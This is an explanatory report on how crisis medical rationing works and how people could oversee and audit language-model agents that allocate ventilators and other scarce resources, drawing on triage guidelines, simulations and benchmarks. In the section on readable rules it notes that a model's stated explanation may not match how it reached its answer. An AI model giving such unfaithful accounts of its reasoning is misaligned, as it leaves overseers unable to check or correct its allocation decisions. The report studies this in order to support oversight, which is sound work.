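# Human oversight and auditability of AI agents that allocate scarce medical resources in crises

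## Medical rationing in a crisis and what an AI agent would do in it

Medical rationing means deciding who gets treatment when there is too little for everyone who would benefit. In a pandemic, an earthquake or a war, a shortage can develop within hours. Hospitals can run out of ventilators (machines that breathe for a patient), intensive care beds, blood or nurses trained to run the machines, and some patients who go without will die. So far clinicians have made these decisions, often from written rules. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read hospital records, operate other software and draft orders, so they could prepare such decisions or make them. An *allocation agent* is a language model that reads data, uses software tools and proposes or carries out the distribution of scarce medical resources.

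People's ability to control such an agent, and to reconstruct afterwards what it did, depends a good deal on the job it would take over. That job already has rules, committees and appeals. Most of the evidence about them comes from government plans and professional guidelines, which are more reliable on what hospitals should do than on what they did. There is less public evidence about agents already in use, and it consists of news reports, companies' own accounts and a few prototypes.

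### From ordinary care to crisis care

US hospitals plan for three degrees of strain. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Care and Scarce Resource Decision-Making*, a chapter of a US government guidebook for hospitals, defines them by the quality of care still possible. In conventional care, the hospital makes the most of its existing beds, staff and supplies, and patients get the usual quality of care. In contingency care, it improvises, for instance by keeping critically ill patients in the recovery area meant for people waking from anaesthesia, but it still aims to give everyone functionally equivalent care. In crisis care, it can no longer do that, and some patients face a much higher risk of death or serious illness because of the shortage. A shortage of a single drug can put a hospital in crisis care if the drug keeps patients alive and has no substitute.

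A hospital short of resources can ration care, move patients out or bring supplies in, and ASPR TRACIE recommends trying all three at once. Clinicians can swap one drug for a similar one, restrict a treatment to the patients who benefit most from it, shorten dialysis sessions, or disinfect and reuse disposable equipment. Taking a machine from one patient to give it to another is reserved for unusual situations.

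*Crisis standards of care* are rules that take effect when demand exceeds supply and shift the aim of care from each patient's best interest towards the best use of resources for all. On paper, they begin with a government declaration. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012), the framework behind much US planning, defines them as a substantial change in care that a state government has "formally declared". The *Crisis Standards of Care Plan* (2018) from Colorado's health department, CDPHE, likewise takes effect only after the governor makes a declaration.

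ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022) counted nine state governments that declared crisis standards. The other 42 (counting the District of Columbia) did not, although at least 39 of those had crisis conditions at some point. In 11 states, hospitals or a hospital association made the declaration, and it is unclear what that gained them beyond public awareness. The review relied partly on media accounts, and some of its classifications were imprecise by its own account, but too many states went without a declaration for that to matter much. An allocation agent's rules ought to change when the standard of care changes. Most state governments never declared that change, so someone would have had to tell the agent.

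Planners try to fill this gap with indicators, which warn of a coming crisis, and triggers, which set off an agreed action. Typical measures include the share of emergency beds holding patients who are waiting for a ward bed and the number of patients per nurse. Software can easily track these numbers. But ASPR TRACIE ranks reports from bedside staff as the most important source of information about how risky care has become, and those reports may never reach a database.

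### Who decides, and who can object

Triage means sorting patients by priority, and the usual advice in a crisis is that someone other than the treating doctor should do it. The California Hospital Association's *COVID-19* (2021) recommends a triage team or committee with no clinical responsibility for the patient, partly for objectivity and partly to spare caregivers the distress of choosing against someone in their care. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, studied detailed written procedures from 32 US states and found that most advise this separation, though some are vague about who sits on the team. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* reports from its literature review that a typical proposal combines a senior intensive care physician, another intensive care professional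 such as a nurse, and someone from outside the unit.

European practice was less uniform. *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) compared guidelines that six countries issued in the first weeks of the pandemic. Belgium's guidelines called for two or three physicians with experience of respiratory failure, and Italy's called for a second opinion in difficult cases. All six countries' guidelines required regular re-evaluation, so a patient could lose a ventilator a few days after receiving it.

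Patients and families will contest some of these decisions, and appeals must be fast enough to help someone who cannot breathe. New York's revised guidelines, as *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* describes them, limit appeals of pending decisions to procedural or technical faults, such as a team deciding to withdraw a ventilator without considering every relevant clinical criterion. Reviewers later examine all cases, at regular intervals, to check whether the teams followed the guidelines. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* proposes a review committee, possibly with lay members, that gives a binding answer within about a day. A patient who needs intensive care immediately can receive it in the meantime, on the explicit understanding that it may be stopped.

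Both schemes depend on someone being able to show which criteria the team applied to each patient. The American Medical Association (AMA) adds a duty to explain the policy to the public and to patients who are denied the resource.

### Dividing stock and choosing patients

Triage teams do *patient-level allocation*, choosing which patient receives a unit of a scarce resource. Usually, someone has already done *supply-level allocation*, dividing the stock among hospitals or regions. Ethicists have written far more about the patient level, and the principles do not apply straightforwardly to the supply level.

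Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Individual Triage*, show why with an imaginary country that has 1,000 new ventilators to divide among four regions. The last two columns give each region's share under two rules that both sound fair.

| Region | Population | Existing capacity | Projected peak demand | Shortfall | Share by population | Share by shortfall per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
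| Capital | 9.0 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 28% | 16% |
| Large deprived urban area | 10.5 million | 700 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 33% | 25% |
| Rural area | 5.5 million | 300 | 2,200 | 1,900 | 17% | 49% |
| Affluent younger city | 7.0 million | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 22% | 10% |

The rural area gets about 170 machines under one rule and 490 under the other. Sharing the machines in proportion to each area's shortfall, ignoring population, would give it about 365. Pugh and colleagues think using shortfall per head is the most plausible way to treat people equally, but they also want to give some precedence to saving the most lives, and for that the raw number of expected patients matters more.

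An agent that ranked regions by survival rate would reward them for turning away their sickest patients. A hundred ventilators, each used for one patient, save 50 people where half of intensive care patients survive and 40 where two in five do, which seems to favour the region with the higher rate. But that rate may reflect stricter admissions, and a neighbour that admits everyone will have a lower rate and run out of ventilators sooner.

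Staffing also matters, because a ventilator can't save a patient without a nurse. Palacios-González, Pugh and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals*, imagine two full hospitals with six intensive care beds each, one with two nurses per shift and the other with three. They would send an additional ventilator to the hospital with three nurses, because a seventh patient has better odds where more nurses share the work. Drawing lots between the hospitals seems fair and would prevent political favouritism, but it ignores this difference in odds.

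### Principles and the score that ranks patients

Saving the most lives is the principle with the widest support. Taken seriously, it counts the time each patient occupies the machine as well as the chance of survival. Pugh and colleagues use a ratio for this:

priority = probability of survival ÷ (expected length of treatment ÷ average length of treatment)

A patient with a 60% chance of survival who needs the machine for ten days, twice the average of five, scores 0.60 ÷ 2, or 30%. A patient with a 40% chance who needs it for five days scores 40% and goes first, despite being more likely to die, because the machine will be free again sooner.

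Triage that aims to save the most life-years also takes into account how long survivors can expect to live, which usually favours the young and the previously healthy. Under 21 of the 32 procedures that Ennis and colleagues examined, triage officers had to estimate survival after discharge from hospital. Among the procedures with a fixed time horizon, one year was the most common, and two procedures used five years. The federal health department's civil rights office had instructed states not to consider long-term survival in triage, because doing so can disadvantage disabled people.

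Giving priority to the worst off means helping whoever is in the greatest danger or, on another reading, whoever has lived the fewest years. This can conflict with saving the most lives, because the sickest patients are often the least likely to recover.

A lottery gives everyone the same chance, but none of the six European guidelines recommended one as the main rule, and lotteries are used mainly to break ties. The guidelines also did not recommend first come, first served, which favours people who live near a hospital or fall ill early.

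Priority for essential workers is justified by what they can do for others once they recover. The Swiss guideline was the only one of the six to protect health staff in this way. The AMA rules out "social worth" as a criterion, while the Institute of Medicine accepts preference for a group when it serves a community goal such as keeping first responders at work. The difference between social worth and service to a community goal is small, and an agent's instructions would have to define it.

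A triage team must estimate who will survive before it can apply any principle that depends on survival, and many US plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to do this. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, European intensive care specialists drafted SOFA at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing. It assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain and nerves, and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients.

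Kaiser Permanente's *Crisis Standards Summary* (2021) describes how a Californian hospital system would use that number to allocate scarce resources. Staff calculate each patient's score and assign a priority group. Every day they work out how many groups the available resources can cover. They reassess patients already receiving treatment, then settle ties within a group.

An updated version, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* used data from adults in 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. SOFA-2 is only slightly better than the old version at distinguishing patients who die from those who live. When one patient from each group is picked at random, SOFA-2 gives the higher score to the one who died about 79% of the time, compared with 77% for the old version, according to *Patient-level reclassification and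 discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. ASPR TRACIE now advises hospitals against making scoring systems a major part of their crisis plans, because the scores predicted death too poorly and often discriminated against particular groups.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Developers make it an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software. The example of a supply hub that has to distribute ventilators can show how the parts work together.

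The model first receives written instructions, which here would contain the hub's allocation policy and a list of things the agent may not do. The agent also has access to data, such as bed counts and requests from each hospital, and to tools, which are functions in other programs that the model can call. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format ("current stock, ventilators"), and the surrounding software runs the query and returns the answer as text. The model uses the answer to choose its next step, which might be another query if a number looks odd. Some agents also have a memory, which consists of notes kept from one session to the next. Finally, the agent either puts a draft in somebody's inbox or sends an order to the warehouse, and a single permission setting can determine which.

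Ardic (2026), in a short review of clinical AI agents, similarly distinguishes agents from older decision-support software by their ability to plan towards a goal, use tools and adjust to intermediate results, with memory optional. Ardic treats human oversight as a deployment safeguard rather than one of the agent's own abilities, so people have to build it around the system.

INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) describes a prototype for disaster triage that has parts of this structure. It opens with a 69-year-old man who has a small cut on his head after an earthquake and is walking around helping others. He looks like a low priority, but he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and may be bleeding inside his skull. The proposed system pulls his records in a standard electronic format, a language model suggests an urgency level with reasons, other models check samples of its reasoning,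 and the clinician makes the decision. On 100 handbook cases, the system chose the exact level 56% of the time, close to the 59% cited for humans.

### How much the agent may do alone

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels by what they may do. At L0, a model explains general facts, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1, it extracts and organises information, such as a medication list from a discharge note. At L2, it makes recommendations about a particular patient but cannot act on them. At L3, it plans and uses tools, so it can gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for a clinician to sign. Each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below, so an L3 agent can still invent facts, as an L0 chatbot can.

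The scale stops at L3 and does not cover an agent that sends the order itself. Up to that boundary, there is a *human in the loop*, who must approve each action. Beyond it, there is a *human on the loop*, who watches the agent act and can step in. A person in the loop may approve actions by reflex, in which case the formal level is a poor guide to who is really deciding.

Deployed systems mostly take in patients' calls and messages, sort them and prepare drafts. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on December 3 that the institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. Caffrey (2026), in *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*, relies largely on a company's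 own description of its service, which pairs AI-supported symptom triage with nurses trained in cancer care. Nurses' time is also scarce, so a system that sorts calls arguably already does a mild form of rationing. Neither service hands out supplies in an emergency, though. Ardic also finds relatively little prospective testing of clinical agents in routine care.

As of early December 2026, there is no documented crisis in which a language-model agent allocated scarce supplies alone, though private or military use could have gone unnoticed. Judgements about how such an agent would perform must therefore rely on simulations, written test cases and related clinical tasks.

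### Twenty ventilators and three hospitals

In a hypothetical case, a regional hub has 20 ventilators, and hospitals A, B and C request 14, 10 and 8. The requests total 32, which is 12 more than the hub has. An allocation agent reads the requests and the hospitals' data and proposes 9 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, but the data from hospital C is six hours old.

The proposal matches a split in proportion to each hospital's request. Twenty machines cover 62.5% of the 32 requested, and 62.5% of 14, 10 and 8 is 8.75, 6.25 and 5, which round to 9, 6 and 5. Either a person or the model chose this rule. It favors hospitals that pad their requests, even though it looks neutral, because it treats each request as a true measure of need. It also leaves out staffing and the patients' chances of survival.

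The stale feed may also make this split wrong. If C's need has risen from 8 to 12 in those six hours, the same rule would now give roughly 8 to A, 5 to B and 7 to C. If C's need has fallen to 4, the split would be roughly 10, 7 and 3. An officer at the hub who sees only "9, 6, 5" on a screen cannot tell which of these situations is real.

This is an L3 arrangement in Ye and colleagues' terms, provided that nothing leaves the warehouse until the officer releases the order. It is also supply-level allocation, and each hospital makes the patient-level choice afterwards. If the officer releases the proposal unchanged, the triage team at C will have five new machines for either eight or twelve patients.

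## How earlier formulas allocated scarce care

Hospitals and state governments were rationing care by formula well before language models could draft an order. Their experience offers a way to test the argument for automating allocation, which goes roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, decisions arrive faster than people can make them.
2. People who triage are slow and inconsistent, and the work distresses them.
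3. A fixed procedure treats like cases alike.
4. Automating allocation would therefore save lives and be fairer.

A procedure can apply the same bad rule to every patient, so the conclusion doesn't follow as directly as it seems to. Some of the evidence comes from simulations that apply rationing rules to the records of real patients who weren't subject to them at the time, and some comes from real programmes that distributed antibodies, vaccines and money.

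### Speed, distress and consistency

How much speed matters depends on the resource. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, replayed the spring 2020 surge in one New York City hospital system as if it had followed the state's rationing rules. Patients were using 28% of the ventilators two weeks before the shortage would have begun and 61% one week before, which left little time to prepare. Once rationing started, about 164 people would have lost or never received a ventilator over 15 days, an average of 11 a day, with 29 on the worst day. A committee that met every morning with up-to-date records could probably have kept up with these decisions.

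Monoclonal antibodies are laboratory-made proteins that can keep an infected person out of hospital if given within days of the first symptoms. *Using a web platform for equitable distribution of COVID-19 monoclonal antibodies* (Leider, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes how Minnesota moved their allocation online in February 2021. A patient, relative or doctor filled in a questionnaire, and the software instantly offered eligible patients a treatment site with room for them. It made 31,559 referrals in 17 months, including 6,650 in the busiest month. When doses ran very short, the platform held a lottery that gave patients with higher risk scores more chances. High-risk patients who were not pregnant received 43% of referrals before the lottery and 77% during it.

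No committee could have answered that many people immediately, so Minnesota is a good real-world case for automation. The health benefit is harder to establish. Unvaccinated users who got no referral were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be hospitalized, but some had not finished the form. The lottery also did not help people who never reached the website. The state did not translate the questionnaire, and 89% of the users who gave their race or ethnicity were white.

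There is less evidence that formulas reduce staff distress, and guidelines mostly assume that they do. A formula could spare staff the choice, but they would still have to carry it out. In the New York simulation, 94% of the patients who were not allocated a ventilator were already on one, so staff would have had to take them off it.

A fixed procedure treats like cases alike only among the patients it covers. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidance in only 26 states, and it varied significantly. Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the Lottery*, applied six US protocols to nine hypothetical patients competing for three ventilators. A healthy 28-year-old firefighter got a ventilator under all five protocols that produced a full answer; the sixth, Nebraska's, had no way to break ties. A 45-year-old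 nurse with severe organ failure got one only under California's protocol, which favours health workers. A 57-year-old man with late-stage multiple sclerosis, but the mildest organ failure of the nine, got one only under New York's.

Sohmer and colleagues write that no two protocols gave the same result, although their table shows the same three people chosen under the Pittsburgh and Florida protocols. Even if a computer had applied each protocol perfectly, the nurse's chances would still have depended on which state she was in. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* calls on ethicists and clinicians to agree when to use a lottery, a weighted lottery or first come, first served, a decision software can't make for them.

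### Ventilator rules replayed on real patients

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used records of 3,707 hospital admissions in the Rochester area of New York State. Every patient had needed and received a ventilator, so the researchers knew who had survived with one (72.6%). Their simulation drew 20 patients at random, put them into ten pairs and allocated a limited number of ventilators. When there were ten ventilators, each pair got one, and the protocol determined which patient received it. Patients who received a ventilator kept their real outcome, and the simulation counted the others as dead.

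The table shows how many more lives each protocol saved than a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group, when there was one ventilator for every two patients. Protocols that use SOFA, the organ-failure score, give priority to patients with lower scores.

| Protocol | How it ranks patients | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | Youngest ten-year band first | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
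| Colorado 2020 | SOFA bands, plus chronic illness and age | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Pure SOFA | Lowest score first | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York 2015 | Three SOFA bands, lottery within each | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland 2021 | Four SOFA bands, plus severe chronic illness | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Every rule saved more lives than the lottery, which supports the claim that formulas save lives. The choice of formula mattered more than having one at all. The worst rule saved only 8.5 more lives per thousand than the lottery, and the best saved about 21 more per thousand than the worst.

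Herington and colleagues suspect that New York's rule did poorly because it has so few bands. The top band held 86% of their patients, so two patients picked at random would fall into the same band about three times in four, and the lottery would decide between them.

Age bands also saved the most life-years, though their legal status is uncertain because they discriminate by age. They helped Black and Hispanic patients most, partly because those patients were younger, averaging 56 and 53 years old, compared with 64 for white patients. Herington and colleagues call New York's near-equality "levelling down", meaning that it holds some groups back for little benefit to anyone else. That seems to understate the benefit to white patients. By the table's figures, moving from New York's rule to age bands would save roughly 70 more Black and Hispanic patients in this cohort and about 25 fewer white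 patients, though the trade may well be worth making.

The differences between protocols were largest at moderate scarcity, around one ventilator for two patients. The reason is arithmetic. If *c* is the number of ventilators per patient, then

lives saved per patient = *c* × (survival among those treated − survival among all patients)

Under age bands with *c* at 0.5, 78.4% of treated patients survived, compared with 72.6% of all patients. Half of that difference is 2.9 percentage points, or 29 lives per thousand. When *c* is close to 1, nearly everyone gets a machine, so the treated patients are much the same people under any rule. When *c* is close to 0, the treated patients may do far better than average, but there are few of them.

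With ten machines for 20 patients, all ten pairs require a choice. Only two pairs do when there are 18 machines, and allocating by age band in that case saved just 5 lives per thousand. That figure is probably too low, since a real hospital could compare all 20 patients and refuse the two with the worst odds of survival.

Walsh and colleagues included the reassessment of patients already on a ventilator, which Herington and colleagues left out, and New York's rule performed worse. Of the people who lost or never received a ventilator, 44.4% would have survived with one. Of the newly intubated patients who received the freed ventilators, 34.8% survived. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = .06), but under a rule meant to save the most lives, the patients who received the freed ventilators should have had the higher survival rate.

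The problem came from the trend in the SOFA score, because the formula counted slow recovery as failure. After a week on the ventilator, patients with a moderate score, or with a low score that had stopped improving, dropped to the lowest priority. They made up 45.5% of those selected to go without a ventilator, and about 61% of them actually survived. Walsh and colleagues tried a correction that sorted the lowest-priority group by current score. It denied ventilators to more people (188 instead of 164), but only a quarter of them would have lived with one, so there would have been about 47 avoidable deaths instead of 73.

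Missing data also made very sick patients look healthy, because the simulation followed common hospital practice and treated a missing test result as normal. Nearly a third of the patients given top priority at intubation lacked at least three of the six parts of the score. Only 20% of the patients with these incomplete scores survived, about the same as in the lowest-priority group. An automated system with this rule would repeat the error for every incomplete record.

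*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to 2,365 patients and eight strategies, including a lottery, first come, first served, and protocols from Maryland, Pennsylvania, California and Saskatchewan. The paper covers only methods and leaves survival and racial differences to a later publication. It shows how much judgement a supposedly fixed procedure can require. A researcher had to read patients' charts to decide whether chronic illnesses were severe enough to count. The team could not turn some criteria into code, such as California's category for metastatic cancer with a year or less to live.

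### Race and the SOFA score

A score mispredicts by race when patients from two groups have the same score but die at different rates. The suspected cause in SOFA was the kidney component, which uses creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, raises creatinine even when a patient is in no immediate danger. The score then overstates the patient's risk of death and lowers their priority for care. Herington and colleagues note that Colorado modified its score in 2021 to reduce this bias, but they simulated the earlier version.

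This seems to change the order of patients more at some hospitals than at others. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 intensive care patients whom staff scored during a real surge, in case rationing became necessary. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest-priority group. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no association between race and priority at two US hospitals. In Rochester, Black patients had slightly lower SOFA scores than white patients.

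These results are compatible, because hospitals admit different people and the scoring systems also considered longer-term survival. One group may really be sicker, so unequal priority doesn't prove misprediction. To check for misprediction, a hospital has to compare predicted and actual deaths among its own patients.

### Antibodies, vaccines and relief money

In 2020, Utah created a points calculator that was later used to decide who received scarce antibodies. According to Deseret News, it gave half a point for each decade of age, one point for being male and one for conditions such as heart failure. It gave two points each for diabetes, obesity, severe immune problems, and being non-white or Hispanic. The calculator was based on data from more than 100,000 infected Utahns, which showed that non-white and Hispanic patients were 35–50% more likely to go to hospital.

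In January 2022 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson attacked the points for race, and a conservative legal group threatened to sue. Utah then removed both race and sex, citing "legal concerns", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022). The change may well have made the score less accurate. New state data showed a weaker link between sex and hospitalization but apparently a stronger one for race, with Indigenous patients facing an added risk of 80% or more. Minnesota had dropped race from its rules nine days earlier, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022).

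The Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022) lists the new points, so anyone can calculate what Utah's change did. For example, an unvaccinated 50-year-old Latino man with diabetes and high blood pressure would have had 8.5 points under the old rules, which required 7.5. Under the new rules he would have had 5.5 and needed 6, so he would no longer have qualified. An unvaccinated 60-year-old white woman with the same two conditions would have had 6 points under both sets of rules, and would have become eligible when the threshold fell from 7.5 to 6.

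In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to allocate its first 5,000 vaccine doses, and it failed within days. The formula ranked employees by a score from 0 to 3.48. Only seven doses went to front-line residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The main fault was the weight on age, which favoured staff over 65 or under 25, and few residents are in either group. Location also counted towards the score, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that residents apparently had no assigned location in the data because they rotate between units.

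The size of the shipment also mattered, because most residents would have been among the first 10,000 recipients but almost none were among the first 5,000, which managers had not realised. After more than 200 residents and fellows protested, Stanford apologised and administrators asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. Stanford's chief medical officer said that the original lists were meant for review but went out as final, so nobody completed the planned human check in time.

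Stanford's formula used no machine learning, only rules that people wrote and a computer applied. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist interviewed for *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020), thought a trial run would have exposed the problem very quickly. At the nearby University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a committee set the priorities, starting from exposure at work. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that just over half of UCSF's first 896 recipients were nurses and residents. The committee had the autumn to prepare, so UCSF is weak evidence about decisions that must be made overnight, but many allocation rules can be settled in advance.

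The federal government made a similar mistake in 2020, when it distributed much of its early COVID-19 relief funding for hospitals in proportion to their revenue. Revenue is easy to look up, but it is a poor measure of how many COVID-19 patients a hospital has or how near it is to closing. Hospitals with well-insured patients received more than similar hospitals with poor patients. Researchers, including the Berkeley physician Ziad Obermeyer, pointed out that counties with large Black populations had greater need than other counties that received the same funding. The government also made separate payments to hard-hit, rural and safety-net hospitals.

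In 2019 Obermeyer and his colleagues had found a similar error in an algorithm that used past health spending to measure how sick patients were. Black patients tended to have lower spending than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

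### Rules that people can read and recompute

All of these formulas were consistent, including several that were wrong. It helped that outsiders could find the faults. When a journalist showed Stanford's formula to Obermeyer, who had no part in designing it, he could point to the variable that had too much weight. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, the law professor Diane Hoffmann argues that the antibody rules could be challenged under anti-discrimination law because their logic was explicit.

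A rule that people can read can still produce bad results. Stanford's managers could read their formula but did not foresee its effects, and the residents saw it too late. Hoffmann also describes how states used rule-based software in 2023 to check who still qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hundreds of thousands of people wrongly lost their cover because of programming errors, bad data and weak oversight.

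Bias is harder to find and correct in a language model than in a scoring formula. The model's written instructions may be clear, but it turns them into a decision through billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. The model can explain its choice, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match how it reached the answer. The same case may also get a different answer on another run. A critic who suspects that the model gives age too much weight has to test it on many cases, because there is no table of points to check, and the developer can't remove the bias by deleting points.

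Unlike the formulas, a language model could also read the charts that Walsh's team had to review by hand, or notice that a 68-year-old doctor now sees patients only by video. One sensible compromise is to let the model extract the facts and leave the ranking to an ordinary formula, so that staff can check both the facts and the calculation. The model could still misread a chart, but the error would appear in a named field where staff could find it.

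An officer at the hub with 20 ventilators can recompute a split of 9, 6 and 5 from the three hospitals' requests with a pocket calculator. If the agent instead proposed 8, 6 and 6, citing better staffing at hospital C, the officer could phone C to check the number of nurses but could not work out why they justified one extra ventilator rather than two.

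## Whether language models allocate accurately and consistently

An officer who cannot recompute an agent's proposal can still test the agent by giving it cases and examining its answers. Researchers have tested language models this way for several years, nearly always with short written cases (vignettes) or old hospital records instead of live patients. These tests measure three things that are easy to confuse.

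*Accuracy* is agreement with a correct answer, such as the triage category that experts assigned to a case. *Consistency* means giving the same answer to the same facts, even when they are repeated, reworded or presented late in a long session. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) treated consistency as engineers do for a gauge, which should give the same reading each time it measures the same part. *Freedom from bias* means that two patients who differ only in something clinically irrelevant get the same outcome. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a model that put every casualty in the lowest category would be perfectly consistent and free of bias, but so inaccurate that many patients would die.

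### The twin-pair test

The *twin-pair test* checks a model for bias by comparing its outcomes on two cases that differ only in one clinically irrelevant attribute. Suppose Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The tester copies her record, changes the name to Andre and the sex to male, and leaves the heart rate, blood pressure, history and medicines the same. The model rates both versions on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the main triage scale in US emergency departments. Level 1 is for patients who need a life-saving procedure immediately, and level 5 for stable patients who probably need no tests or treatment. If Andre gets level 2 and Keisha gets level 3, the pair has flipped, and Keisha waits longer.

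One flip proves little, because the model might also have changed its answer on a second look at Keisha's own record. A tester therefore needs some identical pairs as well:

flips caused by the attribute ≈ flips between twins − flips between identical copies

Random flips should hurt women and men about equally often, so if the flips mostly hurt one sex, that suggests bias even in a noisy model. The test also requires many pairs. If a model flips on one pair in 20, a hospital that tries 20 pairs has a 36% chance of seeing no flips (0.95²⁰). It would need about 60 pairs to bring that chance below 5%.

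A model that ignored the record would pass. Testers can guard against this by adding a fact that should change the answer, such as a seizure, and checking that it does.

### Accuracy on triage cases

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024), later published in a journal as *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (2025), is the test that most closely resembles a disaster. It has 87 cases from the training materials for START and JumpSTART, two protocols for sorting casualties into four colour categories. Green is for patients with minor injuries, who are sent elsewhere; yellow is for those with serious injuries who can wait several hours; red is for those who need help within an hour; and black is for those who are unlikely to survive and get only pain relief and comfort. For example, a 19-year-old with a deformed ankle who is talking normally is classed as yellow, and a 42-year-old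 who has stopped breathing and has only a dying pulse is classed as black.

Kirch and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku, Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old. Every model except Mistral 7B consistently scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, but that is a low standard for deciding which patients get an ambulance first.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the models' accuracy, which was highest with the neutral descriptions in the training manual. Instructing GPT-4 to follow utilitarian principles (roughly, to do the most good overall) cut its odds of a correct answer by about 60%. A drop of that size would take a model from 70% correct to about 49%. Instructions to follow duty-based ethics roughly halved the odds for Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral. A health agency might well open an agent's instructions with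 a paragraph of ethical principles, so it would be wise to test the agent with and without that paragraph.

The commercial models mostly erred by giving patients too much care, and the two open models by giving too little. Kirch and colleagues consider too little care the worse mistake. That seems right for a single patient, but it is less clear in a shortage, where giving a red tag to someone who could have waited may deny a bed to someone who couldn't. The benchmark can't measure that harm because it presents each patient separately, with no competition for resources.

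Handbook cases are also easier than real ones. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three sets of emergency cases. The model chose the right triage level for 79% of cases from the ESI handbook, but for only 52% of Korean hospital records that three experts had re-labelled and 57% of records from a Boston hospital. These figures rose to 82%, 72% and 68% respectively when the model was first shown 40 similar past patients.

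People are not very accurate at this task either. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) cites an international study in which human accuracy was about 44–50% in some settings. The "correct" level in the Boston records is also just what one nurse decided at the time, which could be wrong, so a model that disagrees has not necessarily made a mistake.

There seem to be no published scores on the TRIAGE cases for models released in 2026, though newer models have been given related tests. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) used 112 cases in four categories of urgency. GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 28 of the most urgent cases but only 2 of the 28 in the second-lowest category. Its overall accuracy was 43%, compared with 42% for the much older GPT-4o. Most of the errors overstated the urgency. Overstating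 urgency is sensible for a chatbot advising the public, but if an allocation agent rated most patients as top priority, the hospital would still have to choose among them.

Errors like these could come from poor medical judgement or from caution. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), published in August, separates the two by asking a model how likely an emergency is and then, in a separate query, what to do about it. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to treat the patient as urgent whenever

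probability of an emergency > 1 ÷ (1 + *R*)

The threshold is 10% when *R* is 9 and 50% when *R* is 1. The study infers the *R* that best explains each model's decisions, for models including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A shortage ought to lower *R*, because a false alarm then takes a bed from another patient. An agent tuned for ordinary care could therefore estimate every risk correctly and still allocate badly in a crisis. How far *R* should fall is a question of values, on which models and people may differ.

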